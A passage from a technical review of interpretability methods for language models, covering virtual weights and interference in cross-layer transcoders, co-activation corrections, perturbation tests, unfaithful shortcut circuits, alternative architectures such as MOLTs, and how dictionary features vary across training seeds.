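$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

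Suppose a source feature reads at layer 3 and writes $(1, 0)$ at layer 3, $(0.5, 0.5)$ at layer 4 and $(0, -1)$ at layer 5. A target feature that reads at layer 5 receives the first two vectors, which add up to $(1.5, 0.5)$. If its encoder direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$, the virtual weight is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$. On a prompt where the source has an activation of 2, it adds 1.8 to the target's input. A target at layer 6 with the same encoder direction also receives the third vector, so its virtual weight is 1.5.

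In open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features generally write more than 80% of their output, measured by decoder length, to layers after the one they read. The exceptions are mostly features that resemble single neurons.

Virtual weights leave out the information that attention moves between tokens. Researchers could compute a separate set of weights for every attention head, but those weights would be useful only if researchers also knew which tokens each head attends to and when.

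### Why unrelated features have connections

Most virtual weights don't correspond to any step in the model's computation. All features read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions can't all be at right angles. As a result, two features that never activate together can still have a large virtual weight between them, which researchers call interference.

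Wider dictionaries have more of it. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. About one pair in 3.5 million exceeds five standard deviations by chance. That is rare, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features:

| Features | Pairs | Pairs above five standard deviations by chance |
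|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.5 million | 1 |
| 300,000 | 45 billion | 13,000 |
| 10 million | 50 trillion | 14 million |

If each feature has 20 real inputs, a dictionary ten times as wide has ten times as many real connections and a hundred times as many chance ones.

Trained feature directions aren't random, and this may make interference worse among the largest weights. Overlap between features reduces a model's accuracy if they are often active together, but not if they never are. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. In another of their networks, which represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate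 them.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features from the pruned graphs of addition prompts, spread evenly over the layers, and computed all of their incoming and outgoing virtual weights. They then checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. The smallest weights mostly connected features that were never active together, but so did a significant share of even the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile.

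Some of these connections may be in use on text outside the sample. A feature as rare as the average one in the widest CLT would have been active on only about 1,300 of the 150 million tokens. The test is also inconclusive for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be the reason two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It measures how single weights affect the predictions of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. A badly trained dictionary can't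 be the cause, because the weight runs directly from an input token to an output token.

### Corrections based on co-activation

The obvious remedy is to give less weight to connections between features that are rarely active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

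$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

Weak activations often occur on unrelated text, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that weights each token by the target's activation. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

For example, a source feature might be active on 1,000 of a million tokens, always with an activation of 2. It might have three possible targets, each with an activation of 1 whenever it is active.

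| Target | Virtual weight | Activity | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | On 800 of the source's tokens and 200 others | 0.00048 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.9 | Never on the source's tokens | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.5 | Would be on the source's tokens, but the source suppresses it | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections move A, the real connection, above B, which is interference. Their most serious fault is that they also remove C, even though the source determines whether C is active. Suppression is important in some circuits, such as the one in which recognizing a name turns off Haiku's "can't answer" features. If the suppression always succeeds, the two features are never active together, and the pair looks unrelated in the statistics.

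TWERA makes connections easier to interpret. For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept those to a feature for ultimate frisbee and another feature for naming games.

But removing interference would not explain all the changes in the ranking. Many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values because their features were often active together. Two features can be active together for reasons unrelated to the connection between them, such as both responding to the same word. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA describes the weights less reliably because it depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation.

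Turner and colleagues handle suppression by checking whether the target would have been active without the connection. In the example, they would subtract the source's contribution of $-3$ from C's input and check whether C then exceeds its threshold. They used this method to estimate how much each of their model's 331 million virtual weights affects the output probabilities. Apart from how it treats suppression, the measure gives results similar to expected attribution.

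Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effects raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This is good evidence that most virtual weights can be ignored. But the remaining 30% is still about 100 million weights, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

Better filtering probably won't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half improved predictions on average, most of them very slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, which is still about 8 million weights for a single-layer model. They suspect that the features are the wrong units, and that the same computation might need far fewer connections between better ones.

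### A readable graph for addition

Studying fewer features also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit additions. Their graph for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features. By the random-vector estimate above, a set of this size would have about one chance overlap beyond five standard deviations.

Most connections in the graph make sense given which additions activate the two features they link. They follow the same steps as the trace of 36 + 59, from single numbers through lookup features to properties of the sum. The lookup features also promote the matching outputs directly. For example, the "6 + 9" feature raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Hardly any feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

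The larger graph shows that a "7 + 8" feature plays the same part in other sums, which a single trace could not show. Its weights are not corrected for co-activation, so it also includes suppression. However, the graph describes the CLT, and the model might add numbers by somewhat different steps.

This success may be hard to repeat for subjects such as refusals, because researchers would first have to decide which prompts belong to the subject, and their labels would be less precise. Ameisen and colleagues found most connections outside such restricted sets difficult to understand.

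### Training dictionaries with few connections

Researchers can train a dictionary to have few connections instead of filtering them afterward. In a sparsely connected CLT, each virtual weight has a switch that is either on or off for all inputs. Training optimizes the switches together with the features and penalizes every connection that stays on. The remaining weights can be negative, so features can still suppress one another.

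The first results, for the six-layer model Pythia-70M, were modest. Reconstruction improved as the dictionary was allowed more connections. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, but it wasn't clear that they revealed more than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary. Most features in some layers were dead, which also happened in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way. The method also didn't explain attention patterns, because it took them from the original model.

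Memory is a serious obstacle for wide dictionaries. With 32,768 features per layer, each pair of layers needs 1.07 billion switches. A 36-layer model has 630 such pairs, so it would need 676 billion switches, about seven times the number of parameters in the CLT for Qwen3-8B. Doubling the width would double the CLT's parameters but quadruple the switches. Training could be limited to, say, the 1,000 most promising connections for each feature, but selecting them by co-activation would again miss suppression.

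Feature splitting increases the number of connections. A later feature that responds to animals might need only one input from a general animal feature. If a wide dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection to each of them, and a limit on connections means that some are left out.

### Numbers on a helix

A dictionary can also divide one continuous quantity among many features. Dunefsky and colleagues found an early case in GPT-2, where a few transcoder features, each active for a certain range of years, raised the scores of later years. In such cases, the connections between features may be correct but describe a simple operation in a complicated way.

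Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the model's representation of numbers instead of a dictionary. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to a linear function of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. The others give the number's position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, these quantities form a generalized helix.

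On these circles, adding numbers means adding angles. To compute $36 + 59$ on the circle with period 10, add six tenths of a turn for 36 and nine tenths for 59. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. The same rule works for every combination of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate feature for each.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with a different first number, then replaced the vector for that number with the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix did worse than principal components on some other tasks, including integer division, so the model probably represents numbers in other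 ways too.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts of addition as complementary. Their features for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum resemble precise and rough versions of the clock method. Some of their less important features, which respond periodically and are hard to interpret, may be by-products of the circles. But they also found important features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which the helix can't describe, and the two studies used different models. We can't yet dismiss the lookup table as an illusion, but someone who saw only features like "6 + 9" could easily conclude that the model had memorized unrelated facts.

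### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of features and geometry. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million features instead of a transcoder.

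Ten of its features track the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either feature does alone.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. The ten features approximate this curve well, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. To confirm that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line.

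The next step is much simpler to describe geometrically. The line width lies on a curve similar to the one for character count. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever its width. Described with features, the same operation is a table with a weight for each pair of count and width features, or about 100 entries if each family has ten features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding such a table a "complexity tax".

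Even these researchers found it confusing to read the features one at a time. Dozens of features were vaguely about line breaks, and the passages that activated them didn't show how they differed. The researchers could tell the features' roles apart only after they wrapped text to known widths and measured each feature's average activity at every character count. Features still helped, because before using them the researchers had made little progress and didn't know that line width and character count were separate quantities, or that the model represents the width at the line breaks.

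Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, studied the same task in four open models with 410 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared SAE features for line position with their automatically written descriptions and found that some descriptions did not capture what the features track.

Gurnee and colleagues found that character-count features had very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. Wider dictionaries therefore did not divide the curve more finely, although one explanation for the diminishing returns from width predicts that they would. The researchers did see some splitting of another kind, with three features active at about 20 to 45 characters. One was active for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line.

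### Finding families of features

Gurnee and colleagues could find the family because they knew how to vary the character count. For most concepts, researchers don't know in advance what quantity to vary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for families using only the features' activity.

One study first examined how SAEs for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represent concepts such as temperature, color and years. Ideally, a curve that lies in three dimensions would need only three features, all used for every point. At the other extreme, each feature would cover its own section of the curve. The SAEs fell between these extremes, using many more features than necessary, with ranges that overlapped. To represent years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

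This affects interventions as well as labels. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that changing a single feature often has weak or erratic effects because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. By contrast, moving the activation from the Wednesday average toward the Thursday average changed the model's predictions smoothly.

To find the families, they fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to a record of which features were active. With $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, the logarithm of a pattern's probability is

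$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i s_i\,h_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each individual feature is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features are active together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they are active together less often. Both signs are useful for finding families, because features that cover different sections of one curve are rarely active together. ERA and TWERA would give such a pair a value near zero. Negative couplings don't identify suppression, however, since two features may rarely be active together even if neither suppresses the other.

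The method recovered families for temperature, color and political bias. It also found a family the researchers had not looked for, representing the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Projecting activations onto the space spanned by a family's decoder directions reproduced the original curves better than plotting the feature activations themselves.

The direct comparison with other grouping methods covered only three features for each of three concepts. Features that contribute to several concepts make the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until dictionaries can represent curves as single units. They tested it on SAEs, and a family of transcoder features might be harder to recover because its members can respond to similar inputs but produce different outputs.

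## Perturbation tests and small models with known circuits

Connection weights and activity statistics describe the dictionary, but the original model may work differently. Researchers therefore check a graph's predictions by intervening in the original model, as in the case studies. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence behind them, and the strongest claims require both such an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

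### How to change a feature

The original model has no features to switch off, so researchers change what its MLP layers write. To move feature $s$ from its activation $a$ to a new value $a'$, they add the difference to the MLP output at each layer $\ell$ that the feature writes to:

$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}$$

Subtracting a CLT feature's output at every layer during an ordinary run can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and the model's third MLP layer writes its 0.5 in response to the 1. If a researcher removes the 1, the third layer no longer writes its 0.5, so subtracting another 0.5 there leaves $-0.5$ instead of 0.

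Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs recorded on the unmodified prompt, add the change to each, and hold the outputs at the resulting values. In the example, the third layer's output is then $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Layers after the range run normally, except that attention patterns keep their recorded values.

Nothing inside the range can react to the change, so the result depends on where the range ends. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features from layer 13 onward, so a range that covers those layers blocks the path under test. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely.

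The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the dictionary's features layer by layer within the range, so that they can change in response to the perturbation. But these changes are the dictionary's own predictions, and errors build up as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Constrained patching is therefore the better test of a graph.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

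Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the word X. A researcher suppresses A, and B weakens. This result does little to confirm the edge from A to B, because it was almost certain to happen. The edge is the product of A's decoder direction, the frozen attention and B's encoder direction. The experiment removes A's decoder direction from the residual stream, keeps attention frozen and measures B with the same encoder direction, so it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. If the patching range ends at B's own layer, the result is guaranteed to agree with the edge.

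The effect on C is informative because it depends on the original MLP layers. These layers receive an altered residual stream, and C weakens as predicted only if the change in their output roughly matches B's decoder direction. A test therefore needs to measure the effect at least two steps ahead, on C or on the probability of X.

### Agreement between graphs and ablations

Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the output, over paths of any length, predicted the change in the model's output distribution better than its direct edge to the output. Both predicted the change better than the feature's activation did.

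For pairs of features, they removed the earlier feature and compared the relative change in the later one with the graph's influence score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a high influence score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

The graphs are thus fairly good at ranking connections by importance. However, influence scores have no sign, so the test didn't check whether a feature that should strengthen another did so. The pairs also include direct connections, for which some agreement is built in.

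### Comparing whole models under perturbation

A stricter test makes the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compares all the resulting changes. Ameisen and colleagues changed an earlier feature, or added a feature's encoder direction or a random direction to the residual stream at one token. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

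These two numbers are consistent. If two changes have a cosine similarity of $c$, the best rescaling of one still leaves an error of $1 - c^2$, which is 0.36 for $c = 0.8$. So after one layer, the replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets worse gradually, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large before the next layer, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one.

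Wider dictionaries predicted the direction of a perturbation's effect slightly less accurately than narrower ones, and over several layers they made larger errors in predicting its size. The same dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores, so neither measure can replace a perturbation test.

CLTs and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had similar cosine similarities. PLTs had a lower squared error after one layer, but errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLTs, perhaps because signals pass through more features.

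The case studies look more successful partly because their tests are less demanding. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and check whether a few other groups rise or fall. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse", since a graph also predicts the size of every feature's effect on every other feature.

### Why features need a strong push

Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they activated a feature that had been inactive on a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it ever is in ordinary text.

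They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph correctly describes what the features do. Constrained patching changes a feature's output in only some layers, and the dictionary leaves part of each MLP output unexplained. Suppose a later feature normally receives an input of 1, with 0.6 from features a researcher has found and 0.4 from an error node that carries the same information. Setting the known features to zero leaves 0.4, which may be enough to keep the later feature active. Setting them to the negative of their original values gives $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which turns it off.

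The required perturbation strength also depends on the number of features in the group. In the acronym graph, the group for "say D" as the first letter contains six features, while the group for "say A" as the second letter contains one. Reversing that single feature had only a minor effect on "DAG", but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect.

Strong interventions are weaker evidence about the original prompt. An effect at $-5$ shows that the model can respond to the direction, but the model would never produce that activation by itself. The effect doesn't show how much the feature contributed at its normal value.

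### A two-step circuit that a CLT describes in one step

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so a failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong with the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is $+1$ or $-1$ and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

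The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

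$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each input and each neuron has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the result.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It used only eight features in the first layer, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly.

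A single feature can do this because there are only 16 possible inputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$ and 0 for the other 15. But the resulting circuit wrongly predicts the effect of interventions. On this input, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1 in the original network, and removing $e$ before the second layer reduces $i$ to $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. The CLT's circuit computes $i$ directly from the inputs, so it predicts that $i$ would stay at 1.

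PLTs trained on the same network recovered the two steps. Their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output. The second transcoder learned to read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although the residual stream also contained the original inputs.

The CLT's loss function favors the shortcut. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little penalty. In a TopK dictionary it adds none, because TopK limits only the number of active features. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues does count the joined length of a feature's decoder directions, but this length grows slowly with the number of layers. If a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined length is $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features have a total length of $N$. For nine layers, that is 3 instead of 9. The tanh function in the penalty further reduces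 the effect of the extra length.

The shortcut also lets a CLT merge features that only repeat the same information from layer to layer, which is why its graphs have shorter paths. The loss can't distinguish this repetition from a computation with real intermediate steps.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, more of their features should be active in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later ones. In PLTs trained jointly under the same conditions, L0 was similar in every layer.

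Other CLTs don't show such a strong imbalance. In the replication by several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues report that the number of active features generally rose through the layers and dropped sharply only in the last few. In the Qwen3-8B dictionary of Zhuo and colleagues, the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 had 13.8 active features, far more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and Zhuo and colleagues also attribute this to the small penalty for writing to later layers. Training therefore seems to favor early features, but how strongly varies with the model and the training method.

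Lange and colleagues also compared CLT and PLT attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all direct contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, while in the PLT graphs the contributions were spread evenly over the layers. Different groups had trained the two dictionaries, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

Their main case is a passage from the MIT software license, which Gemma continues with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes all forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs. Together they select "sell". The second group is also active on other lists of verbs, responding to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls. Setting it to $-0.7$ times its original value changed "sell" to "selling". This intervention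 had a similar effect on the verb's form in a license the researchers made up.

They found no counterpart to this group in the CLT graph. The graph's late features received input mainly from features in the first two layers. Those early features identified single tokens or were active on all text. Someone using only the CLT would conclude that the model had memorized the license, while someone using the PLTs would conclude that it combined general knowledge of grammar with a small memorized correction.

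The steering results show that the original model responds to the verb-form direction, so the CLT graph probably omits something real. They don't prove that the PLT graph is correct. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might recite the license by lookup and that the PLTs might have added intermediate steps the model doesn't use.

### Objections to the toy model

The paper's first version was a post on an online forum, and its readers raised several objections. One commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts the wrong behavior in new situations. The commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the original network's, and suggested trying values other than $+1$ and $-1$.

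A lookup table built from features like the one above has such inputs. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network gives $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, while all four lookup features give 0. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their circuits would differ, but no test of their answers would distinguish them.

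Another reader argued that one MLP layer is enough to compute the whole function, so a one-layer description might be acceptable. Lange and colleagues replied that the network they built uses two layers, and that a CLT is meant to reveal how the original model solves the task. Their reply is convincing if the goal is to understand the mechanism or predict the effects of interventions, but the one-layer description is just as good for predicting outputs on the 16 original inputs.

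The same reader thought the license example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the loss function makes such omissions systematic and that more case studies were under way. The toy network and the training loss support the claim that the loss encourages omissions, but a single prompt can't show how often language model graphs omit a step.

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

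PLTs cannot skip layers, but they can still misrepresent what happens within one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected $p$ and output $p$, although the original layer doesn't treat this point differently from any other. The features for the three individual inputs shifted so that they no longer activated on $p$.

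The new feature alone represents $p$, which otherwise takes three active features. Such features became more common with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty. The output on $p$ is still correct, but the response to small changes in the input is wrong. Suppose the feature writes $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer lowers only the first output, while the feature lowers all three to 0.9.

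This may help explain why wider dictionaries were less faithful under perturbation. They have room for more features that fit particular inputs, and text collections contain many repeated passages. Nobody has shown that such features cause the decline in faithfulness.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a larger testbed in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which are what a transcoder is supposed to find. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, with an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

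They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the correct width and the correct number of active features. Its normalized error was only 0.01, but when they matched each neuron with the most similar feature, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of just 0.71. An SAE trained on the same outputs had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.47. Transcoders thus recovered the true units better than SAEs, but an error of 1% did not mean that they had found all of them. One possible reason is that a dictionary can miss rarely active neurons with almost no increase in average error.

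### Matching the response to small changes

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its slopes, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In the absolute-value example, the original layer's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for the first three inputs. The memorizing feature has a one in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians. Computing the full matrices for a large model would be extremely expensive, but it is enough to compare their effect on random vectors $v$:

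$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

This removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the three individual inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder could avoid the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because in a model with superposition, one concept may use ten neurons that also help represent others, and the Jacobian then includes small responses unrelated to the concept.

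*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that, in late layers of Gemma 3, ordinary transcoders matched the original layer's Jacobian less closely than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Replacing features with more flexible units is another option. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe an architecture called MOLT, partly in response to the lookup tables that transcoders learn for addition. Each unit still has a direction $e_t$ that decides when it is active, but it then applies a matrix to the input instead of writing a fixed vector:

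$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function. The product $U_t V_t$ has low rank, so it responds to the input along a limited number of directions, between 32 and 512 in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One unit can therefore perform the same operation on many inputs that would each need a separate feature in a transcoder.

On the middle layer of Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a better combination of sparsity and reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders had nearly stopped improving at the largest sizes, though poor tuning may have contributed. On the 18-layer research model, MOLT Jacobians were substantially closer to the originals at the same L0. Transcoder Jacobians got worse as the dictionary grew, while MOLT Jacobians were more stable. This agrees with the perturbation results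 for CLTs of different widths.

Some of the advantage comes from the design. With ten active features, a transcoder's Jacobian has a rank of at most ten, while ten MOLT units of rank 32 can reach a rank of 320. At equal L0, a MOLT can therefore do much more per active unit, but each unit can be harder to understand. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* reports that it is about as easy to tell when a MOLT unit is active as when a transcoder feature is, but harder to tell what the unit's matrix does.

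MOLTs also complicate attribution graphs. Their units have no fixed output direction, so researchers have to use SAE features as nodes and label each edge with the units that carry it. Some edges in the first graphs made sense, but many ran through units that respond to common words such as "is". Others added no information, such as an edge from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature that ran through a "France" unit.

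*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) presents a closely related design in which the matrices have full rank but share parameters. This design also achieved a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, with or without skip connections. It is unclear which of the two designs gives better explanations.

### Penalties for skipping layers

Lange and colleagues propose smaller changes that would keep the CLT. They consider the most promising to be measuring the length of a feature's decoder direction at each layer separately and penalizing the sum. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers would then be $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$, the same as for using a separate feature at each layer. They also suggest allowing features to write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about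 400. A feature could still skip steps within those five layers, but not across the whole model. A third proposal is to reward features whose activity follows that of the model's own neurons.

They had not tested any of these when they published the post. One reader had already tried separate lengths while training CLTs for Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. The decoder vectors varied more in length, which made the sparsity penalty harder to tune. The experiment was small and informal, and it measured only the distribution of active features. A direct test would be to train the modified CLT on the XOR network and check whether its second-layer features become active.

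## Retraining from a new seed, and neurons as a comparison

Researchers can check how much of a dictionary comes from the model without tracing any circuits. They can retrain the dictionary from different random starting weights and see which features reappear. They can also compare its features with the model's neurons, which need no additional training.

### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

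Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one run may correspond to feature 20,416 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

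By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two 131,000-feature SAEs for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Each additional run lowered this figure by less than the one before, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

The overlap was smaller in wider dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and it grew with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity. This may explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found an overlap of more than 90%.

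Many features without a match had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a label saying so scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. The feature paired with it in the second run responded to short strings inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear in another run, and a single run misses interpretable features that another would find.

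A shared seed can also mislead researchers who compare public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite, for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. When features in neighboring layers of that suite are similar, the shared starting weights may be part of the reason.

### What a matching rule can miss

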